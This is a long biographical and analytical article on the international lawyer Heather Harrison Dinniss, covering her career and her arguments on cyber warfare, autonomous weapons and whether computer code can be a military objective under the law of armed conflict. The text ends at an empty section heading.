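# Heather Harrison Dinniss: career and work on the law of cyber warfare and military technology

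## Education, posts and advisory work

Heather A. Harrison Dinniss is a New Zealand-trained international lawyer at the Swedish Defence University in Stockholm, which educates Sweden's military officers. She studies how the law of war applies to new military technology, chiefly cyber operations, autonomous weapons and the use of drugs or devices to enhance soldiers. Her book *Cyber Warfare and the Laws of War* (2012) developed from her doctorate at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). She has since written on whether computer code can be a lawful military target and, with her colleague Jann Kleffner, on how the law treats enhanced soldiers.

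### The law she works with

International law has two sets of rules on war. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may resort to force. Its main source is the United Nations Charter of 1945, which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. *Jus in bello*, which most lawyers now call international humanitarian law (IHL) or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight once a conflict has begun.

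The UN Charter's rules on the use of force and international humanitarian law (IHL) operate independently. A state that starts an illegal war and the state it attacks must both follow IHL. A lawyer assessing a new kind of operation must therefore ask separately whether it amounts to force or an armed attack under the Charter, and whether an armed conflict exists, since IHL does not apply without one. Harrison Dinniss divided both her thesis and her book between these two bodies of law.

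Within IHL, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 mainly protect people who are in an enemy's power or out of the fight, such as prisoners and the wounded. The rules on choosing and attacking targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Conventions and applies to conflicts between states. Some states, including the United States, never ratified it, but many of its targeting rules bind every state as customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as obligatory. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), matches each of the Protocol's main targeting rules to its customary counterpart.

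Distinction is the most basic of them. The parties must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. Distinction also rules out indiscriminate attacks, such as those using a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as IHL requires.

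An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the rule compares expectations, a court or an inquiry has to judge the commander on what was foreseeable beforehand, not on how the attack turned out. The duty to take precautions also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

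A telephone exchange that carries both an army's orders and a city's emergency calls is what lawyers call a dual-use object. Its military use can make the whole exchange a military objective, in which case the principle of distinction does not bar an attack. The attacker must still weigh the advantage of cutting off the army's orders against the harm to people who can no longer call an ambulance, and must consider whether cutting a few lines would achieve the same result as bombing the building. Most communications networks are dual-use, which is one reason cyber operations are so hard to judge under rules written with bombs and shells in mind.

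Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. States carry out these weapons reviews themselves, without international supervision, and do not have to publish the results.

States have made few treaties on the newest technologies, and groups of experts have partly filled the gap by writing manuals. The model for cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual*, which an international group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. It was published in 2013, and a broader second edition followed in 2017. Both editions set out short rules that the experts took to be existing law, with commentary on how they interpreted the rules and where they disagreed. The manual does not bind states, and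 its influence comes from use. The University of Oxford's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) describes it as a resource for legal advisers and policymakers around the world, and reports a new contribution on the peaceful settlement of cyber disputes. Harrison Dinniss has worked on similar manuals for outer space.

### From Wellington to London

Harrison Dinniss took a BA and an LLM with honours at Victoria University of Wellington, according to staff biographies on the blog of the Centre for International and Operational Law, her unit in Stockholm. She is a barrister and solicitor of New Zealand and has worked in private practice. Before 2011 she also taught at Victoria, the LSE, and the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London. The centre gives no dates for her private practice or for each teaching post, so their order is uncertain.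 In the acknowledgements to her book, she credits Andrew Ladley of Victoria with encouraging her to continue in postgraduate study.

She went to the LSE for that study, and the school holds her doctoral thesis, *The status and use of computer network attacks in international humanitarian law* (2008), under the surname Dinniss. Her supervisor was Christopher Greenwood, then a professor at the school and later a judge of the International Court of Justice. Christine Chinkin, another LSE professor of international law, supervised her during Greenwood's sabbatical and later commented on a draft of the book. According to Harrison Dinniss, Greenwood kept her aware of the danger of being too technical at the expense of the law, and Chinkin's insights are the basis of the passage on method.

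Michael Schmitt and Chaloka Beyani examined the thesis. Beyani taught international law at the LSE. Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, had already written on computer network attack and went on to direct the *Tallinn Manual* project. Harrison Dinniss calls Schmitt a mentor and thanks him for numerous comments on the text as she turned the thesis into a book. They later served together on one of the space law manuals, and they have disagreed in print about cyber targeting.

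The New Zealand Defence Force funded part of her research through its Freyberg Scholarship, and LSE research studentships funded another part. The military funding is relevant because her work concerns what armed forces may lawfully do, and she names the sponsor in the book.

### The centre in Stockholm

Harrison Dinniss joined the Swedish Defence University in 2011, when it was called the Swedish National Defence College. She was a postdoctoral research fellow at its International Law Centre when her book appeared in 2012. The centre has since been renamed the Centre for International and Operational Law. "Operational law" is the armed forces' term for all the national and international law that bears on a military operation. The centre accordingly defines its field to include the use of force, the law of armed conflict, human rights, peace operations, responsibility for what goes wrong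 in those operations, and Swedish law on conflict and crisis.

Jann Kleffner, her co-author on enhanced soldiers, was already head of the centre when she arrived. Kleffner took that post in 2009 and became a full professor in 2013, according to *Curriculum Vitae* (Kleffner, 2020). The job included managing the budget, recruiting and supervising staff, and applying for grants. Kleffner, a German lawyer, completed a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam in 2007 on how the International Criminal Court shares its work with national courts, and taught there before moving to Sweden. Kleffner was also one of the experts behind the first *Tallinn Manual* and contributed to the second.

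The Swedish Ministry of Defence commissioned research worth 5.3 million kronor from the centre between 2010 and 2012, and the Swedish Research Council and the Swedish aid agency paid for projects on organised armed groups and on the overlap between human rights law and IHL. Cyber operations were a recurring theme, and Kleffner lists a conference on international law and cyber warfare at the university in 2014 and an expert roundtable with Stockholm University in 2017. Several people there worked on Harrison Dinniss's subject, including Marika Ericson, whose doctorate, under Kleffner's supervision, dealt with the lines between cyber crime, cyber terrorism and cyber war.

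The centre also teaches law to soldiers. Sally Longworth, a former lecturer there, was responsible for legal training in courses that the Swedish Armed Forces commissioned for senior military personnel, according to Stockholm University's *Sally Alexandra Longworth*. Another lecturer, Pontus Winther, taught the international law of military operations on both the military and the civilian programmes. Kleffner taught a 15-credit course on the law of armed conflict and a 30-credit advanced course, equal to a full semester, on the international law of military operations. He was also the examiner for every course in the field.

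Harrison Dinniss's own share of this teaching is much less clear. Senior lecturers at Swedish universities normally teach, but her public biographies list no course, programme or group of officers that she has taught in Stockholm. They do record her earlier teaching in Wellington and London.

Her present title is also uncertain. The centre's blog lists her as a senior lecturer, but its staff list is old, since it still shows Ericson as a doctoral candidate. The latest dated use of the title is in the Humanitarian Congress' *Heather Harrison Dinniss*, a speaker biography for a meeting in Vienna in March 2019. She was still at the university in 2024 or later, when she joined a panel in London for the British launch of a manual on space law. The University of Exeter's announcement, *Experts mark crucial work to clarify international law governing military activities*, introduces her as "Dr Heather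 Harrison Dinniss, from the Swedish Defence University", without a job title.

Ericson appears to have taken over leadership of the unit. GCSP's *Dr Marika Ericson*, an undated profile from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls Ericson a senior lecturer and Head of Department for International and Operational Law. The profile must be later than Kleffner's list of January 2020, because it credits Ericson with a doctorate that the list does not yet show as complete. Both "department" and "centre" seem to be current names for the unit. Mouratidi (2024), a doctoral candidate there, used "department" in a biographical note in June 2024, while Swedish Defence University's *How international law can make a difference* (2026), an interview with the lecturer Annette Lyth, places Lyth at the Centre for International and Operational Law.

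### Expert groups and manuals

Much of Harrison Dinniss's work outside the university has been in groups that advise governments or try to set out the law for them. According to the Humanitarian Congress, she has sat on groups that advised Sweden's government about cyber operations and autonomous weapons. It does not give dates or describe her role.

The autonomous weapons group may have been a working group at Sweden's Ministry for Foreign Affairs that delivered its final report in November 2016. The dates fit, but no public source links her to it. It was not the Swedish delegation on international law and disarmament (Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen), whose 2020 report on lethal autonomous weapons, *Dödliga autonoma vapensystem*, does not include her among its thirteen listed members. Her biography is also a year older than that report.

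Her work with the International Law Association, a long-established private body of international lawyers that examines unsettled areas of law through committees and study groups, is better documented. Harrison Dinniss belonged to its study group on cyber terrorism from 2014 to 2016. *Study Group Report Study Group on Cyber Security, Terrorism and International Law* (Fidler, Buchan and colleagues, 2016), the group's 123-page report, lists her among its sixteen named authors. The report is evidence of her involvement, but because it was written collectively, it is weaker evidence of what she would have written alone.

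Harrison Dinniss then worked on the law of outer space. From 2016 to 2018 she was a core expert on MILAMOS, a project McGill University in Montreal launched in October 2016 to write a manual on the international law of military uses of space. The project published its rules in July 2022. Jakhu and Freeland (2022), in *McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space*, do not list her among the participants, and explain that they left out people who withdrew or did not take an active part. In 2018 the University of Adelaide, at first a partner in MILAMOS, ended its involvement and joined Exeter, Nebraska and the University of New South Wales at Canberra in a rival project, the Woomera Manual. Harrison Dinniss became a core expert on that project the same year. The matching dates suggest that she moved with the Adelaide group, although she may have had reasons of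 her own.

The McGill experts agreed on 52 rules for peacetime and periods of tension, and deliberately left out the law that applies during armed conflict. The Woomera Manual, which Oxford University Press published in 2024, has 48 rules. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations*, they cover peacetime, times of tension and crisis, and armed conflict. Only the Woomera project's scope therefore included the rules on targeting, which are Harrison Dinniss's own field. The questions the manual addresses include whether a state may place nuclear weapons in full orbit, and whether jamming another state's satellite communications breaks the ban on the use of force.

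The 48 rules were a collective effort, and none should be attributed to her alone. The University of Adelaide's *Our People* lists 25 core experts, including Schmitt, several serving officers and lawyers from defence and justice ministries. All took part in a personal capacity, and their remit was to state the law as it is, not as it ought to be. The experts discussed the law and wrote first drafts at a series of workshops. According to the University of Adelaide's *Drafting The Woomera Manual*, an editorial board did most of the work of finalising the rules and commentary, after consulting states in The Hague and receiving outside reviews.

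### Autonomous weapons

Nearly every biography of Harrison Dinniss mentions autonomous weapons, which Bruun and colleagues define as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The author note in her 2012 book already lists "advanced and autonomous weapons systems" as a research interest. She later took part in the Swedish advisory group and a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm on 10 and 11 November 2022. Her own views are harder to find on this subject than on her others, and no known article or talk sets out her position on whether such weapons are lawful or how states should regulate them.

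The workshop brought together 27 legal experts from states, international organisations and universities. They discussed how far IHL lets a commander rely on a machine when making the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require. They also disagreed about what it means to aim at a "specific military objective" when the weapon works from a programmed profile of its targets. Some lawyers accept a class of targets as specific enough, while others insist on one particular target. States also differ over how much a user must know about a system's likely behaviour, and how far ahead of an attack the user can make the necessary judgements.

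Bruun and colleagues thank Harrison Dinniss by name for sharing her knowledge and experience, but they take sole responsibility for the report's contents. The workshop also ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so readers generally cannot trace a particular argument in the report to her. However, Bruun and colleagues write that all the participants, including her, supported the view that autonomous weapons are "additive to, but not a substitute for" humans in decisions to use force. That view leaves open how much of a targeting decision a commander may hand to the machine.

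## The thesis and book on cyber warfare

When Harrison Dinniss wrote her thesis, very few computer network attacks were publicly known, and armed forces kept their tools secret. She asked network engineers to check that her hypothetical cases could really happen. Her main claim is that the existing law of war can mostly adapt to the new technology, so states do not need a new treaty.

She takes her definition of a computer network attack from the US Department of Defense. Such an attack uses computer networks to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information in computers and networks, or the computers and networks themselves. "Information" here includes the code that runs a machine as well as the files stored on it. An attacker who stops a pump by changing its software is therefore attacking information, even if nobody cares about the data. She leaves aside electronic warfare, such as jamming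 a radar with electromagnetic energy.

Harrison Dinniss argues that people act from physical places and data sit on physical machines, in answer to lawyers who wanted a new convention because they saw cyberspace as a separate place with no borders. She also points to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which held in 1996 that IHL applies to all weapons, including future ones. Where an old rule fits badly, she goes back to the principle behind it.

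### Two dams

Dinniss opens with the Dambusters raid of 16 May 1943, in which nineteen Lancaster bombers attacked three dams that supplied electricity to industry in the Ruhr. They breached two and lost eight crews. Fifty-five years later, she writes, a twelve-year-old boy broke into the control system of the Roosevelt Dam in Arizona. According to federal authorities, he could have released 489 billion gallons of water without knowing it.

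In an appendix, she cites a later article that contradicts the second story. According to the article, the hacker was 27, the hack took place in 1994, and the computers belonged to a water facility in the Phoenix area, so he could never have controlled a dam. She keeps the example because it illustrates how a new method might achieve an old effect.

It is weak evidence that anyone could do this, but the same chapter includes stronger examples. In 2000 Vitek Boden, a former employee with a grudge, got into the control system of a water and sewage plant in Queensland 46 times in two months and dumped sewage into rivers and parks. In 2007 researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory hacked a replica of a power plant's controls and made a generator destroy itself.

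### When a cyber operation is a use of force

The UN Charter does not define the force it bans. Most lawyers take "force" to mean armed force, excluding economic and political pressure. Chemical weapons had already raised doubts about what counts as armed force, since they have no blast. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie argued in 1963 that their use counts as force, partly because people call them weapons and partly because they destroy life and property. Dinniss finds only the second reason convincing, because politicians use military language loosely, as when they declare war on drugs or poverty.

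However, she does not think an attack's results alone should determine whether it is a use of force. A long embargo can do as much harm as bombing, yet states have not treated the American embargo on Cuba as a use of force. Schmitt had proposed weighing several factors, including how severe, immediate and direct the harm is. Harrison Dinniss instead identifies four features that distinguish computer network attacks from conventional ones, and asks whether any of them places such an attack outside the ban on the use of force.

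*Indirectness.* Many cyber operations cause harm only indirectly. An attacker might alter a hospital's records so that soldiers receive the wrong blood, or corrupt satellite navigation so that a missile goes astray. The ICJ had already addressed indirect force in 1986, when it held in Nicaragua's case against the United States that arming rebels could be a use of force but merely funding them was not. Harrison Dinniss concludes that what matters is how closely the state's act is connected to the violence that follows.

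In a cyber attack, the target, the weapon and the damage may all be intangible. Harrison Dinniss thinks the weapon's intangibility matters least. A wrench is a tool until someone kills with it, and malicious code is "an almost pure expression" of what the attacker intends. Intangible damage is a harder problem. If an attacker corrupts a database and nobody is hurt, she does not regard the loss of data alone as enough to violate the ban on the use of force.

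Some writers argued that a cyber attack crosses no border, or that its target is in a place the law does not reach. Harrison Dinniss replies that force does not need to cross a border, since a state that attacks a visiting head of state uses force within its own territory. She adds that the target of a cyber attack is always on a server somewhere. The difficulty with location is finding out where the attack came from.

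A cyber operation may cause anything from irritation to mass death, whereas a bomb does roughly the same thing wherever it lands. States therefore cannot classify all cyber operations together as force or not force. They have to look at each one, and even the attacker may not know how far the effects will spread through connected networks.

She concludes that a computer network attack is a use of force if it directly or indirectly destroys physical property, injures people or kills them. An attack is not a use of force if it affects only information, or if its physical results are minimal or were not foreseeable, but it may still be unlawful interference in another state's affairs.

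The hospital case does not fit this conclusion well. Dinniss describes a clear chain from the altered record to the soldier's death, then cites "gut instinct" for the view that this cannot be what the Charter means by force. Yet the death is physical and foreseeable, so her test appears to cover it. She never quite explains whether the test or the instinct should prevail.

### Armed attack and the problem of attribution

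The ICJ treats an armed attack, the trigger for self-defence, as a graver form of force. It looks at an operation's "scale and effects" and excludes "mere frontier incidents". A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

Dinniss accepts the gap and argues for a narrow reading of armed attack in cyberspace. In her view, a cyber operation gives the victim a right of self-defence if it kills and destroys on the scale of a conventional attack, but not if it wrecks an economy without physical harm. She concedes that many catastrophic operations would be of the latter kind. She prefers the narrow reading because of the danger of escalation, since a victim acting in self-defence may use conventional force, and a mistaken judgement about a computer intrusion could therefore end in bombing.

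She does accept self-defence against an imminent attack, so even a minor intrusion can justify force if it signals one. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria after, according to press reports, specialists had hacked into the Syrian air-defence network. Had Syria noticed its radar being manipulated, she argues, it could lawfully have used force at once, because the intrusion pointed to an air strike. A hidden access point, or "backdoor", in a government computer would not be enough, because it might be there for spying and nobody could tell whether an attack would follow in days or years.

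A state that suffers a lesser attack can go to the Security Council or take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that a wronged state may take to make the other comply with the law. Before taking countermeasures, it must ask the other state to stop or make amends, and the measures must be proportionate and reversible. She thinks cyber operations work well as countermeasures because a state can switch another's electricity off and then on again.

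All of these responses require the victim to know who attacked it. Attackers can hide their identity by forging the address their data appear to come from, or by working through a botnet, a network of other people's computers they have secretly taken over. In 1999 an attack on the US Department of Transport seemed to come from a server in Maryland run by followers of the spiritual movement Falun Gong. Investigators traced it to a computer at the address of China's Ministry of Public Security. Dinniss also discusses the attacks that overwhelmed Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites in 2007. Some came from official Russian addresses, but Russia said outsiders had taken over those machines, and most security analysts agreed.

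The law makes this worse for the victim. The ICJ puts the burden of proof on the state that claims self-defence. Collecting that proof takes time, and force used long after an attack has ended starts to look like an armed reprisal, which is illegal.

### When the law of armed conflict begins to apply

Dinniss has no doubt that IHL governs the cyber operations in an ordinary war. It is harder to say whether IHL applies to a computer network attack on its own. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, holds that the first shot between two states is enough to start an armed conflict. Dinniss doubts that states treat it that way. In 1904 the Russian fleet fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, thinking they were Japanese warships, and the matter ended with compensation. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS *Stark* by mistake and killed 37 people,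 and the United States accepted an apology and payment.

Harrison Dinniss infers that states look at what the other side seems to have intended. In the thesis abstract, she says that IHL applies where the attacker is perceived as intending harm and where injury, death, damage or destruction is foreseeable. Schmitt had proposed that either intended or foreseeable harm be enough. She worries that foreseeability alone would leave no room for honest mistakes and would raise the question of what the attacker could have foreseen.

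The attacker must also be a state or an organised armed group, and a group's attacks must be protracted. Her wording of the test is not entirely consistent. In the chapter itself, she writes that the attack must be one intended to cause "or which actually causes" physical damage, which is much closer to Schmitt's view.

She applies the test to the Syrian raid. Switching off an air-defence network injures nobody and breaks nothing, so it would not start an armed conflict by itself. If aircraft then use the opening to bomb, IHL applies, and lawyers may date the conflict from the computer attack, perhaps minutes or hours earlier. She says this would have been the case if the raid had "escalated further". On the ICRC's view, the bombing alone would have been enough.

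The reliance on perceived intention is open to criticism. Dinniss says that the existence of an armed conflict is a question of fact, so that governments cannot argue their way out of the rules. A test that depends on what the victim thinks the attacker intended gives governments back some room to argue, particularly when the victim does not know who the attacker is.

### Civilians at the keyboard

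Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack while they do so, and the enemy may prosecute them for acts that would be lawful for a soldier. This matters in cyber warfare because armed forces hire so many civilians to run their systems. For example, the cell that handled information operations for the US Southern Command consisted entirely of contractors.

Dinniss asks how closely each kind of work is connected to harm to the enemy:

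- *Launching attacks.* A civilian who carries out an offensive computer network attack takes a direct part, just like one who picks up a rifle. It makes no difference whether the operation does damage itself or only blinds a radar before an air strike.
- *Supporting the attack systems.* A network used to launch attacks is part of a weapons system. Civilians who keep it working during an operation, especially while it is under attack, take a direct part. She is inclined to follow Schmitt in treating routine maintenance differently.
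- *Generic IT support.* Installing updates and setting up security on an ordinary military network is not direct participation. She compares it to civilians laying barbed wire on a beach before an expected landing.

The legal status of the last group is harder to determine when somebody attacks the network. Guards who defend a military base against the enemy take a direct part in hostilities, so a cautious lawyer would tell the technicians to leave their desks as soon as an enemy attack begins. But defending a network seldom hurts anyone, and Dinniss thinks this may be enough for the technicians to keep their civilian protection. Civilians may also defend property against ordinary criminals, and a technician watching an intrusion usually cannot tell whether the intruder is a criminal or an enemy soldier. Dinniss leaves the answer to the facts of each case, which gives technicians little guidance.

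Soldiers have a related problem, since they must distinguish themselves from civilians and a uniform is invisible online. Harrison Dinniss considers requiring military attacks to come from designated military internet addresses, but she notes that software searching the internet could then find every such computer within minutes.

### "Attacks" and "operations"

The dispute with Schmitt concerns the words "operations" and "attacks" in Additional Protocol I. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives, but most of the detailed rules that follow restrict attacks, which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Everyone in the debate agrees that a cyber operation that kills civilians or wrecks their property is an attack, but they disagree about whether one that merely shuts down a civilian system is.

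Schmitt reads Article 48 in light of the detailed rules and takes "operations" to mean attacks. On this reading, an armed force could direct a cyber operation at a civilian system as long as it neither intended nor could foresee injury, death, damage or destruction. In support, Schmitt points out that states have long accepted psychological operations, such as propaganda aimed at civilians, which would be illegal if Article 48 covered every military operation.

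Knut Dörmann, a lawyer at the ICRC, reached the opposite conclusion by widening the meaning of "attack". The Protocol's definition of a military objective mentions "neutralization" as well as destruction, so Dörmann argued that disabling an electricity grid without breaking it is also an attack. Dinniss rejects this reasoning. An army can neutralise a gun battery by shelling it until the crew takes cover, so the term "neutralization" does not imply that non-violent acts are attacks.

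Harrison Dinniss argues that the drafters meant different things by "military operations" and "attacks". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol describes military operations as movements and other activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Article 57 also distinguishes the two terms, first requiring constant care for civilians in all military operations and then listing specific precautions for attacks. An army moving through a crowded town must take care even if it never fires. Similarly, she argues, a cyber operation connected with the use of physical force must be aimed at a military objective, even if it does no violence itself.

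Limiting her rule to operations connected with physical force addresses Schmitt's point about propaganda, which can remain lawful because it is not part of applying force. But the limit also makes her rule narrower than it first appears. If an armed force disabled a civilian bank's computers during a war, with no link to any physical strike, her reasoning would seem to leave the operation outside Article 48.

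Dinniss admits another awkward result of her reading, that a state might lose an option once a war begins. She also wonders whether a civilian system that an attacker must disable to make an air strike possible has already become a military objective. She still prefers her reading, because Schmitt's would let armed forces target civilian objects deliberately. She regards that as breaching a limit that states set in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which says that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces.

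The *Tallinn Manual*, which Schmitt directed, later defined a cyber attack as a cyber operation reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Governments have disagreed about how much that covers. France took a wide view in 2019, when its defence ministry wrote that an operation can be an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily. Israel took a narrow view in 2020, when a senior government lawyer said that an attack requires expected physical damage. Both positions depend on the meaning of "attack", as Dörmann's argument did, rather than on Harrison Dinniss's reading of "operations".

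### From thesis to book

The book came out four years after the thesis, and by then Harrison Dinniss had some of the examples she had lacked. In the chapters on force, armed attack and armed conflict, she discusses Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. Stuxnet was a far better illustration than the Arizona dam because it caused real physical damage at a closely guarded site. She also covers the communications shutdowns that governments ordered during the Arab Spring.

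The law had also developed by 2009, when the ICRC published guidance on what counts as civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. The test is whether an act is likely to cause enough harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether it is meant to help one side against the other. Harrison Dinniss uses this guidance in the book when she discusses both launching attacks and generic IT support. In 2008 she had only the records of the expert meetings that led to it.

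Harrison Dinniss said in her thesis that she lacked the space to deal properly with states' responsibility for armed groups. Her book has a new section on self-defence against non-state actors. It also has a separate section on proportionality, which covers knock-on effects and dual-use systems separately. Cultural property, which had its own chapter in the thesis, is covered more briefly in the book as part of a chapter on specially protected objects.

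The framework stayed much the same. Harrison Dinniss still examines indirectness, intangibility and locus, considers the attacker's intention when deciding whether an armed conflict exists, and separates military operations from attacks. She kept that last distinction despite Schmitt's comments on the manuscript.

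## Whether computer code can be a military target

In 2015 the *Israel Law Review* carried an exchange about whether computer data can be an "object" in the law of targeting. Harrison Dinniss (2015), in *The Nature of Objects*, argued that the code that runs a machine can be one. Kubo Mačák (2015), in *Military Objectives 2.0*, argued for including all data. Michael Schmitt, who had examined Harrison Dinniss's thesis, defended the view of most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts that data is not an object.

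Whether data is an "object" matters because the two-part test for a military objective, an "effective contribution to military action" and a "definite military advantage", applies only to objects. If data is not an object, it can be neither a military objective nor a protected civilian object. An army could then erase a country's tax records without breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects, as long as the loss caused no physical harm.

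### Why most of the Tallinn experts excluded data

The experts relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". They reasoned that data is neither, and that it also falls outside the ordinary meaning of "object". In their view, the rules on targeting apply to an operation against data only because of its effects on something else, such as disabling a control system so badly that engineers have to replace parts.

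A minority of the experts disagreed because, under the majority's view, armed forces could freely delete valuable civilian records. The majority replied that this was an argument about what the law ought to be. The second edition, published in 2017, kept the phrase "visible and tangible", according to *Military objectives* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of legal notes and worked scenarios.

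### The argument for code

Harrison Dinniss first divides data into two kinds. Operational-level data, or code, makes a machine work, and includes operating systems, applications and the instructions in a factory controller. Content-level data is what the machine stores or displays, such as documents, photographs and archives. Deleting a word processor takes away something the computer could do, while deleting a letter written with it leaves the computer working as well as before.

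She then turns to the Red Cross commentary. In her 2012 book she had argued that the phrase "visible and tangible" was there to distinguish a thing from an aim, since "objective" can mean either. Mačák makes the same point and quotes a passage a few paragraphs later that contrasts tangible things with "the general objective (in the sense of aim or purpose)" of an operation. This distinction limits what an army can attack. It can bomb a bridge, but if the enemy's hope of victory were also a target, it could justify bombing almost anything that kept that hope alive.

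The dates support her argument. Engineers standardised the internet's basic protocols in 1986, a year before the commentary appeared, and the first internet-based attack, the Morris worm, came in 1988. The commentary can hardly have been meant to settle the status of code.

This explains the choice of words, but it does not show that code is an object. In his encyclopaedia entry on military objectives, which Mačák quotes for the same contrast between things and aims, Marco Sassòli also says that only "a material, tangible thing" can be a military objective. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the commentary influenced the Tallinn experts but did not decide the matter for them. Their appeal to the ordinary meaning of "object" does not depend on the commentary.

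She next argues that the majority's reading leads to an unreasonable result. The *Tallinn Manual* accepts that malware can be a weapon, and weapons are among the clearest examples of military objectives. But if only tangible things are objects, then Stuxnet, a weapon that damaged nearly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, could never be a military objective.

If code is not an object, the rules on attacking objects do not stop anyone from deleting it. Iran could have wiped Stuxnet from its own or anyone else's machines without having to show that it was a military objective. That result is odd, though it would do Iran, the victim, little harm. Harrison Dinniss's comparison with poison gas may be the stronger point. Dispersed gas may be detectable only at the molecular level, but nobody doubts that a canister of it is a target. She sees no difference in principle between gas in a canister and code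 in a computer.

She also cites the trials of Krupp and IG Farben executives after the Second World War, in which American military tribunals judged the seizure of industrial property in occupied Europe. The laws of war on plunder covered intangible property, such as shares in a company, as well as factories and machines. More recently, American courts have held that electronic records are "tangible things" under the Patriot Act, but she mentions this only in passing because it is domestic law.

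The plunder cases support her argument less than the example of gas does. They concern taking property, and someone can take over a company without touching anything in it. They don't settle whether someone can *attack* an intangible thing. The Tallinn majority also denied that data is property in the strict sense, though a minority again objected.

Harrison Dinniss leaves most content-level data out of her analysis. Other rules already protect some of it, including medical records and cultural archives. She also notes that people back up content more often than other kinds of data. That reason is practical but legally weak, since a building remains a civilian object even if its owner could rebuild it.

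### Location in a network

An object can become a military objective through its location, which usually means geography. A mountain pass has no military character of its own, but an army that holds it can stop the other side from moving. When states adopted the Protocol in 1977, several NATO members, including Britain, Canada and the United States, put on record that an area of land could be a military objective.

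Harrison Dinniss asks whether a position in a network can count in the same way. A node is any point in a network, whether a physical device or a piece of software, that processes or forwards data. If enemy messages have to go through one node, that node is valuable for the same reason as the pass, regardless of which country the machine is in or what else it does.

She points out that the comparison has a limit. The internet breaks a message into packets that can travel by different routes and reassemble at the destination. If one route closes, the packets take another. A node is therefore like a mountain pass only where there is no good way around it, as with the single link between a remote base and the outside world. Even then, she adds, it may be more useful to listen to the traffic than to stop it.

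France has taken "location" in a more conventional sense. Its 2019 position, as quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit, gives the places from which cyberattacks are launched as its example. Under that reading, a server used to launch an attack would qualify. A busy network junction that carried military traffic but was not used to launch attacks would have to qualify on another basis, most obviously its use.

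### How narrowly to define the target

A cyber operation may be able to remove one program and leave the rest of the computer running, whereas a bomb destroys a building and everything in it. After researchers exposed the spying program Flame, somebody, presumably its creators, sent a command that erased it from many of the infected machines. Harrison Dinniss asks whether an attacker who can be this precise must also define the target as a piece of code or a single component instead of the whole computer or system.

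Whether code can be a military target affects how much civilian harm an attacker has to count, because when a dual-use object qualifies as a military objective, the whole object does. Shared networks are the norm. Michael McConnell, a former US Director of National Intelligence, estimated in 2010 that 98 per cent of American government communications travelled over civilian networks.

Her example is a dual-use switch, a device that directs traffic through a network, running code that has been altered. Suppose that one side altered the code for a military purpose, while civilians continue to use the switch. The other side could define its target in three ways:

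| Target | What becomes a military objective | What civilian damage the attacker must count |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Every cable, device and program in it | Harm to people, and damage to civilian objects outside the network |
| The switch | The device and the code on it | All of the above, and damage to the rest of the network |
| The altered code | Only that code | All of the above, and damage to the switch and its other software |

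The physical damage may be identical in all three rows. If the operation ruins the switch, an attacker who defined the target as the code must count that loss as civilian damage, while one who defined it as the switch does not. Broader definitions therefore make an attack look more proportionate. The Tallinn majority's view that code is not an object rules out the narrowest definition, so the target can be defined no more narrowly than the switch.

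No rule in the Protocol expressly requires attackers to define a target as narrowly as possible, but Harrison Dinniss considers several that support doing so. Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a city as one, which would weigh against treating a whole network as the target when only two of its nodes matter. But it is hard to say when nodes are "clearly separated and distinct", particularly if they are software. Besides the general duty to minimise civilian harm, Article 57 requires attackers who can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage to attack the one likely to endanger civilians least.

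The last of these rules comes closest to a duty of precision, but it applies only if the attacker has a choice. If deleting the altered code would stop military use of the switch for an hour and destroying the switch would stop it for a month, the advantages are not similar and the rule does not apply. An attacker may also be unable to access the code.

Costa Rica went further than the text of the Protocol in 2023, when it said that states must assess military objectives in cyber infrastructure at the "lowest level practically possible", meaning each computer, cable, router or other device that can be separated from the system. This would rule out the first row of the table in most cases. But the smallest unit it covers is a device, so it does not require an attacker to single out the code.

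### Mačák and Schmitt

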